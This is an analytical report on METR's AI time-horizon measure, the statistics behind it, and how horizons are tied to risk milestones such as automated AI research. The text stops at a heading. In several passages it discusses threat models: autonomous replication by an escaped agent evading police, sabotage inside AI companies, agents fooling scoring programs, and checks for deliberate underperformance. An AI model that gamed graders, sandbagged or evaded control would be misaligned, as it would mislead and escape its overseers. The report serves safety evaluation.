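# Linking AI time horizons to specific risks: from an hour to a month

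## What a time horizon measures, and the levels from an hour to a month

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time they take a human expert. A system with a time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The measure applies to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, look at the results and continue for many steps without a person choosing each one. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated horizons for models going back to 2019 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months.

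People soon began using METR's chart of time horizons against release dates in political arguments. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from the University of California, Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the U.S. senator Bernie Sanders. Some researchers and companies also name the horizon at which a particular danger begins, and lawmakers may want to write those numbers into law. Whether that could work depends first on what a time horizon measures, which is much narrower than a phrase like "AI can do a week of work" suggests.

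### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR starts with tasks from three suites, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes: RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning), HCAST (a broader set of hard software tasks) and SWAA (small computer tasks at the short end of the range). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170. A typical task is to write a working function or train a classifier, and it comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

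METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. METR usually collects about four human attempts per task, discards the failures, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human timing, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

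METR then runs each agent six times on every task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers look for and rescore runs in which the agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the work.

At this point METR has, for each agent, a long list of successes and failures at tasks of known length. It fits a logistic curve to them. Write t for the human time and p for the agent's chance of success:

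ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time the task length doubles. METR estimates both for each agent, then solves for the task length at a chosen p. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

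For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR originally measured time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) relayed in a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is about five and a half times the second, close to the factor of five that Kwa and colleagues had found typical. This ratio implies a β of roughly 0.57, so the odds of success fall by a little over 40% each time task length doubles. On the same curve, GPT-5 has about one chance in four of completing an eight-hour task and one in eleven of completing a forty-hour task. An agent therefore succeeds at some tasks much longer than its horizon and fails at some much shorter ones.

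The gap between the two readings can be much wider. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and barely more than one hour at 80%. Some of that may be noise in β. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that one common slope for all models predicts held-out results better than a separate slope for each, and with a common slope the ratio between the two horizons is the same for everybody. Still, anyone who quotes a horizon without its success rate has left out half of the measurement. (Here, as in most writing on the subject, a horizon is the 50% one unless another figure is given.)

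The 50% success rate at an agent's time horizon is an average across tasks, so the agent can already be dependable on some tasks of that length. GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon. It solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal multiples of time may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Above half an hour the curve is close to straight, which supports using levels that start at an hour, at least up to the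 length of the longest tasks.

### What the number leaves out

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, expressed as the working time they take people. It is most often misread as the time an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would write in stages, so an agent might finish a 40-hour task the same day. The 40 hours count only working time, so the same task would take one person with an ordinary job a calendar week.

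The human in the comparison is also new to the project. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and agents without prior context, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would often need less time.

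METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A one-week horizon on METR's suite is therefore no evidence of a one-week horizon in a field such as laboratory biology.

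Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than most jobs because a program has to be able to grade them. Agents do worse when people judge the whole result, by an amount that is disputed but could be large. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports calculations by the writer Ramez Naam from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On tasks from real work, Naam put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Naam's figures are one writer's adjustment of company data and deserve some caution, but an error of even a quarter of that size would move a model from one of the levels below to another.

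### What counts as one task

In METR's sense, a long task is a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts. A good example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers what they have already tried. If an agent solves a thousand math problems in a row, each of which takes a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for one sentence is similar, because many people could divide the text and search at the same time, so the total length of the job is a poor measure of its difficulty.

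This rule is easy to apply to an hour of work and harder to apply to a month. Cotra, who had joined METR before writing *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), points out that splitting the work of fixing one failing test among several people would not help. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has parts, but they overlap. A team would normally split up a month-long project, and might finish it sooner as a result. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces.

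Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project into self-contained pieces that workers could complete without seeing the whole might itself take two months. But the possibility makes the upper end of the scale hard to interpret. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, that has been about the same as the time one person would need working alone. For longer tasks, the two measures could diverge quickly, and a model's horizon in solo hours might rise sharply without a similar increase in what it can do.

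### The four bands and when models reached them

This report divides the scale into four bands, each named by its lower end. A month here is about 167 working hours, one-twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year.

| Horizon band | Lower end, in human working hours | Doublings above the previous band | When the best measured model got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 1 | | o3, April 2025 |
| A workday | 8 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
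| A week | 40 | 2.3 | GPT-6 Astra, at about this level in November 2026 |
| A month | about 167 | 2.1 | No published reading |

The first row is fairly secure. On the January 2026 task suite, OpenAI's o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, and its whole 95% confidence interval (74 to 201 minutes) lies above an hour. Anthropic's slightly older Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of exactly 60 minutes (32 to 106), so one could argue for naming it instead.

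It is less clear which model first reached the workday level. Claude Opus 4.5, added to the chart in December 2025, measured 320 minutes, but the top of its interval was just over 12 hours, so it may have reached that level before Opus 4.6, which followed in February. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve away from extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. That is the best single estimate, but it is very uncertain. The 95% interval, as Cotra gives it, runs from 5.3 hours, in the hour band, to 66 hours, in the week band.

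The interval is so wide because there are too few long tasks. To find the length at which an agent's success drops to one half, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that length, including many that the agent fails. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed a human on only 5 of those. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that were longer than eight hours. With so few failures, the curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move that point a long way.

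On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) ran the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put any upper bound on the model's abilities from the results. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly from information that Anthropic supplied. For about half a year, the best-known measure of AI progress could not be used reliably on the best models.

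METR responded on November 20, 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks of up to 200 hours. This takes the suite past the lower end of the month band for the first time. They also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, on which models perform much worse than they do at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. Faisal cites a report in The Information that several of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That places them around the threshold of the week band, perhaps slightly above or below it. The human times for the new tasks are also mostly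 estimates, so the old weakness at the long end remains, though it now affects longer tasks.

The November estimate of 3.6 months is about half the long-run doubling time of seven months, measured over 2019 to 2025. It lies between the two doubling times from the January 2026 suite, which were about 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration came from METR's change of tasks in January, which reduced the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 because older models scored lower on the new suite and recent ones scored higher. The growth itself is not an artifact of the method, since the fit for each model's time horizon does not use release dates.

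The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person's time and another's would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could mean anything from 17 to 92 hours.

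The month band begins slightly more than two doublings above the start of the week band. If a model has a 40-hour time horizon in November 2026 and each doubling takes 3.6 months, its successors would reach 167 hours around the beginning of July 2027. The ends of METR's interval give late March and late September. These dates are extrapolations, and the trend could speed up or slow down.

### From a length of task to a danger

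A time horizon does not measure harm. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover or the number of jobs that AI could displace. Linking horizons to danger also requires a risk milestone, which is a stated capability at which a particular serious harm becomes feasible. The link is a claim of the form "a model with a horizon of so many hours can probably do this dangerous thing", and it can be wrong even when the horizon is right. METR does not use the chart alone to judge whether a model has reached a milestone. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, and it drew on its own tests of the model and on information from the company.

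Automated AI research is the most common milestone, because AI systems that can do this work might speed up their own improvement and bring every other danger sooner. Autonomous replication means an AI system getting and keeping the money and computers it needs to run copies of itself without human help. In cybersecurity, people worry that agents could break into systems that now take skilled people hours or days to crack, or keep an intrusion hidden for weeks. They also worry that AI could give someone the expertise they lack to make biological weapons, though much of that work is done by hand in a laboratory and is very different from the tasks in METR's suite.

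## The argument from task length to danger

Getting from "this model has a 40-hour time horizon" to "this model can do something dangerous that takes an expert a week" requires four premises:

1. The harm requires a connected piece of work that takes people about that long.
2. Success on test tasks carries over to that work.
3. The agent is reliable enough at that length.
4. Nobody can shorten the work by splitting it up, trying many times or adding human help.

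If a model's time horizon is much shorter than the harmful work, people who use this argument conclude that the model cannot do the work yet and rule the danger out. If the horizon is as long as the work, they conclude that the danger has arrived.

Shortcuts matter only for ruling out a danger. If a clever user can cut a month of work down to days, a model with a short horizon may still be dangerous, whereas a model that can already do the whole month needs no shortcut. The gap between tests and reality matters both for ruling a danger out and for ruling it in. A model that does better in the world than on tests may be dangerous despite a short horizon, and one that does worse may not pose the danger its long horizon suggests. Agents have mostly done worse in the world, so a short horizon is decent evidence that a danger is absent, while a long one is much weaker evidence that it is present.

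### How much connected work a harm takes

Autonomous replication is a long task in METR's sense because each step depends on the steps before it. An AI needs money before it can rent computers, and then has to keep both while people try to shut it down. Mass fraud can be split into short tasks that don't depend on each other. Writing a personal scam message to each of ten thousand people, at twelve minutes a message, would take one person a year, but an AI with a 15-minute time horizon could write most of the messages.

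Even for connected work, human time is hard to define when tasks are long. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original study, discussed this problem in a January note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026). Unlike METR's tasks, most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, because METR had no tasks in which an agent talks with a person over several rounds. Converting a statement like "this attack would take a team six months" into a horizon takes a lot of guesswork. For many catastrophic harms, there is no human time to convert because nobody has ever timed the work.

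### Whether test results carry over

In a November 2025 report on an OpenAI model, METR noted that agents could solve many hour-long programming challenges but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In a note for METR, Kwa puts horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from images of a screen, at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At that ratio, a 16-hour software horizon would correspond to about 10 to 24 minutes of visual computer use. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

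Outside METR's suite, length can also be a worse predictor of success. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer as a person would, sorts its tasks by how long a skilled user needs. Agents found 76% of the tasks over two hours hard, but also 44% of those under half an hour, partly because they had trouble seeing and handling what was on the screen. Kwa mentions a similar puzzle in software. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the models' success rate did not correlate with the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours in it, and Kwa does not know why.

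Critics say METR's own tasks are part of the problem, and Nathan Witkin calls them contrived and unrealistic in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. This may be hard to fix because companies can train models on any kind of task that a program can grade, so automatically graded tests tend to resemble what models have practiced. In November 2026, METR tried a task that was harder to grade and asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

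All of this weakens the argument that a long horizon shows a danger is present, and mostly strengthens the case for ruling dangers out. But harmful work is not always messy. Success at breaking into a computer system is easy to check, for example, and agents do best on tasks with goals like that. Anyone relying on the gap for reassurance has to ask whether the danger is more like programming or more like organizing a party.

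### Success on tasks longer than the horizon

The reliability an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. Someone who can keep trying without penalty may be content with one success in ten, while an agent that has to hide from investigators for months may not survive one bad mistake. The 50% horizon is only one point on the curve of success rate against task length, so estimating the chance of success at other lengths requires knowing the curve's shape.

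Take a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR's January 2026 suite could measure reliably. Suppose that the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, which is close to typical. The odds of success then halve each time the task length doubles. At the horizon, h, the odds are even, so at length t they are h to t, and METR's logistic formula reduces to:

p = h / (h + t)

For a 40-hour task this is 16/56, or 29%. For a month-long task of 167 hours it is 16/183, or 9%.

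The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, with the time horizon as the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. This would explain why an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot just do two days of work in a row. It has a 50% chance of completing the first eight-hour day and only a 25% chance of completing both. With a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour task and a 0.07% chance of completing a 167-hour one.

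Ord's curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own did, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave it up and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton adds a second number, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task, so the formula becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the agent gets further into the task if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

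| Curve, with a 16-hour horizon | 40 hours, one attempt | 40 hours, ten independent attempts | 167 hours, one attempt | 167 hours, ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 29% | 97% | 9% | 60% |
| Ord's constant failure rate | 18% | 86% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | 30% | 97% | 6% | 46% |

The choice of curve makes a modest difference for a week of work, but for a month, METR's curve gives a success rate about 120 times as high as the constant failure rate does. The curve Ord now prefers is much closer to METR's, which is a reason not to be reassured by the 0.07%. However, the January suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so every number in the table is an extrapolation.

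The curves also give different estimates at very high reliability, which matters for work that allows no mistakes. Ord reports that the declining-rate curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and neither fits the data clearly better. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost all of them free of faults.

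Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR overstates it roughly tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower average success more than the easy ones raise it. Moss's method gave a horizon of about 5 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42 minutes. METR staff replied in the comments that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to every task at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Careful people can get such different answers from the same dataset that a claim that some model is "80% reliable at a day's work" needs a wide margin of error.

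All the formulas in the table also assume that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis. They estimated the difficulty of each task from how 26 AIs had done on it, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve called a spline. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, the spline predicted success better than a straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where the curve is flat.

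For the strongest AIs, whose horizons lie far above that stretch, the two methods nearly agree. The result matters more for future horizons, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily on tasks longer than a day. They warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again. If it were nearly flat between a week and a month, a model that had just reached a 40-hour horizon would already be close to 167 hours. Dangers that look seven months apart on the current trend could then emerge almost together. A steep curve over that range would delay the later danger.

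### Repeating, splitting and human help

The ten-attempt columns in the table assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because some tasks suit a model and others do not. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs by one AI at one task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test built on auditing work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have passed at least once in eight tries 99.99% of the time, but it did so only 87% of the time.

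*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like METR's can arise even if the failure rate is constant within every task, as long as some tasks have low rates and others high ones. The curve therefore cannot establish Ord's reading, that agents become less likely to fail as they go on. If tasks do vary in this way, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 29% to 66% at 40 hours and from 9% to 24% at 167 hours, well short of the 97% and 60% in the table. For most of the leading models in Zhao's main analysis, METR's repeated runs agreed with one another even more than this variation would predict, so the real gain is probably smaller still. It then matters a great deal whether the harmful task suits the model, which can't be determined from an average over test tasks.

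Repetition also has practical limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for repeated trials hold only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. A failed break-in may alert the defender, or a failed fraud may get the account closed. Someone also has to recognize which attempt worked. METR calculated how much perfect selection could add by imagining an agent that matched the best performance on each task among all the agents METR had tested. This composite agent had a time horizon of about 10 hours when OpenAI's newest model had a horizon of less than 3. METR considers the figure biased upward because picking the best result on each task favors agents that got lucky.

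Splitting a task can raise the chance of success far more than repeating it, if someone checks the pieces. Under Ord's constant failure rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon almost always fails at a 167-hour task, even with ten attempts. If the task is split into 21 pieces of about eight hours each, the agent has a 71% chance at each piece. If a person checks every piece and allows up to three independent attempts at it, the agent completes a given piece 98% of the time and all 21 about 59% of the time. This takes less than a third of the work of ten attempts at the whole task.

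The pieces of a long task may also be easier on their own than as part of the whole. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800, largely because it had to work from longer lists of numbers. When Zhao supplied the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. This was a toy problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing real work.

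The method depends on having a checker. Checking dangerous work can take much of the expertise needed to do it, so splitting the work helps a skilled attacker more than a novice. An AI company has plenty of experts to check intermediate results. An AI replicating on its own has no human help by definition, so the fourth premise is better supported in that case, though the AI might still check some of its own work.

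### METR's case for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, is the fullest public example of using a short time horizon to rule out dangers. METR considered two dangers. The first was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or otherwise causes a very rapid increase in AI capabilities. The second was autonomous replication, which METR calls rogue replication. METR also considered what OpenAI might develop over the following six months, because a company can run a dangerous model internally before releasing it.

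METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons this estimate might be too low. Leaving out seven tasks that seemed faulty raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting as successes the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR searched samples of the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose and found none, though it described this evidence as weak. It also tried versions of the model on two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and all five attempts at each project failed.

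METR next made a deliberately aggressive projection. It combined many plausible values for the model's true horizon with many plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. To allow for secret progress, it assumed that OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other ways of extrapolating might give a longer horizon, so METR settled on a ceiling of 20 hours.

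An agent at that ceiling would still fail more than half the time on projects longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding an old Flash video game based on playing it. Its 80% horizon would be around five hours, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take a day.

METR judged this too unreliable for a tenfold research speed-up because people would spend too much time checking the work. In at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth as long as writing it would have, so engineers who had to review all of it could not work ten times as fast even if the AI wrote it instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need close to full automation of engineering, with very little oversight. METR also cited its early 2025 experiment, in which experienced open-source developers got little or no benefit from AI, even on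 short tasks, although agents already had time horizons of about an hour.

On replication, METR emphasized that an escaped agent would have to evade fraud teams and the police. This would require much more complex operations than the test tasks, with far fewer mistakes. Given this and the gap between benchmarks and real settings, METR concluded that on-trend models were very unlikely to succeed at replicating.

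The strongest part of this argument is the measurement, and the weakest is the first premise, because METR explained why 20 hours was too little for either danger but did not say how many hours would be enough. The conclusion also depended on there being no sudden breakthrough and on assurances from OpenAI. METR had not independently verified these assurances, one of which was that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information. METR also left out sabotage within AI companies, which an agent might manage without being able to replicate itself or automate research.

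GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours, is twice METR's ceiling of 20 hours, though it was reported well after the six months that the projection covered. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra can replicate or speed up research tenfold, because an argument that 20 hours is too little doesn't establish that 40 hours is enough. But METR's argument from a short horizon no longer applies to a model at that level, so ruling out those dangers requires other evidence.

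## What horizon would be enough to automate AI research

METR argued in 2025 that a 20-hour horizon was too short to automate AI research, but did not say what would be long enough. Others have since named figures. A 2026 proposal would halt AI development at a two-month horizon, while one prominent forecaster expects AI to need a one-year horizon, at 80% reliability, just to take over the coding part of the work.

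OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), METR gave the U.S. government two reasons to worry about automated AI research: AI systems might improve faster than their developers could safely manage, and anyone who stole or copied an automated researcher could use it to develop harmful systems quickly.

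### What counts as automating research

METR's milestone is the one it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI research capability. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI treats the superhuman scientist as an early indicator and the faster pace as a late one. It has committed to halt further development if a model reaches Critical, until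 it has specified adequate safeguards.

This text dates from April 2025, and its definitions were still in force in autumn 2026, although OpenAI has said it will change them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for going beyond the current framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied that framework in September, and at the end of that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the rules meant to codify the company's new practices as unfinished. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but none for self-improvement.

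Anthropic has used a doubling of the pace of progress as its threshold, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the 2026 forum post that contains the two-month proposal.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as automating most research and engineering once giving them up would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. If half the staff do half the work, this is roughly a twofold speed-up. The paper sets a separate threshold for AI that could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with relatively little computing power and only a handful of human helpers. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never reach this second threshold, even if it automates most of the research.

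### From a share of the work to a speed-up

Suppose AI makes a fraction f of the work instant, and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole job then takes 1 − f of the time it used to, so:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work gives a twofold speed-up, 80% gives fivefold and 90% gives tenfold. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten again.

These figures are ceilings because AI's share of the work is never instant. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people would, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s). With 90% of the work automated at ten times human speed, the speed-up is about 5.3. Time that people spend checking the AI's output lowers s, which is why METR emphasized code review so heavily.

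Making researchers ten times as fast also doesn't make progress ten times as fast, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labor. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, includes a formula for combining the two. If the amount of computing power stays fixed, the formula implies that AI software improves faster by a factor of:

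(1 / (1 − f))^α

Here α measures how strongly research output responds to extra labor. Kwa estimates that it is between about 0.1 and 0.35, based on assumptions that are educated guesses. The table compares the three numerical milestones using the top of that range and a value near the middle.

| Milestone | Share of work, if labor were the only limit | Share of work, α = 0.35 | Share of work, α = 0.2 |
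|---|---|---|---|
| METR: researchers 10 times as fast | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Anthropic: progress 2 times as fast | 50% | 86% | 97% |
| OpenAI: progress 5 times as fast | 80% | 99% | 99.97% |

METR's milestone may not be the hardest to reach, even though it has the biggest number. With these values of α, researchers working ten times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.2, so METR's level is close to Anthropic's or somewhat below it. OpenAI's fivefold pace is much further away than either. The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI measures against 2024, so the chips it has bought since then could account for some of the acceleration.

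### From a horizon to a share of the work

A horizon is a length of task, so turning it into a share of the work requires knowing how long research tasks are. In the simplest case, every research task takes an expert t hours, and agents with a horizon of h hours succeed at a rate of h / (h + t), as on the typical version of METR's curve. If people redo the failures and nothing else takes any time, then f = h / (h + t) and the formula for the speed-up becomes:

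speed-up = 1 + h/t

A tenfold speed-up therefore needs a horizon nine times as long as the typical task. That is 72 hours if research consists of day-long tasks, 360 hours (slightly more than two working months) if they are week-long, and about 1,500 hours (nine working months) if they are month-long.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, which would make research 1.33 to 2 times as fast. Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a typical task length of 5 to 16 hours, and a tenfold speed-up at a horizon of 48 to 144 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is slightly below the low end of that range.

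OpenAI's own tests make that hard to believe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation built on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI counts as below its indicative threshold for High, let alone Critical. The simple formula probably overstates the speed-up because it leaves out checking and assumes real research is as tidy as METR's test tasks.

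Kwa's model has automation rising more slowly than the formula implies. With its parameters at their middle values, and software and computing power growing at their early 2026 rates, the odds that AI can do a given piece of research work rise about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, AI would do 90% of the work around the beginning of 2029. Horizons would by then be about 190 hours, a little over a working month, if they had doubled every seven months since Opus 4.5, or nearly three working years if they had doubled every 3.6 months. So even someone who accepts a particular forecast of automation can't derive a precise horizon from it.

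### Horizons in forecasting models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, includes a horizon requirement in its forecasts. Its AI Futures Model estimates when companies will have an automated coder, meaning an AI that can do all the coding in AI development. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, cut the median estimate of the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

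If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, this one-year requirement corresponds to a 50% horizon of about four working years. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, AI would reach that level in early 2029. Kokotajlo's older requirement of three years would add only about six months, since tripling the horizon takes 1.6 doublings.

The shape of the growth matters far more. Each doubling might be easier than the last, for example because a one-year project requires mostly the same skills as a six-month one. Horizons would then grow faster than exponentially. According to Kwa, who helped to create the time horizon measure, the parameter that controls this in the AI Futures Model can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. The AI Futures Project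 still regards METR's trend as the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

Kwa's own model therefore doesn't use time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and directly models the share of research that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as software and computing power improve. Three of its assumptions are deliberately cautious: growth is never faster than exponential, AI never automates all of the work, and extra effort on automated tasks can't make up for slow progress on the others. Its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research in 2032.

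Two parameters affect this date most. One is how much better AI must get to automate each further slice of the work. Kwa's range for going from 50% to 73% automation is 4.5 to 67 times as much effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips. The other is how quickly new software improvements get harder to find. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

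The difficulty with this approach is measuring the share of work. Kwa suggests estimating it from controlled trials, staff surveys or records of agents' work. A regulator might reasonably prefer a horizon because it at least comes from a standard test.

### The proposal to halt at two months

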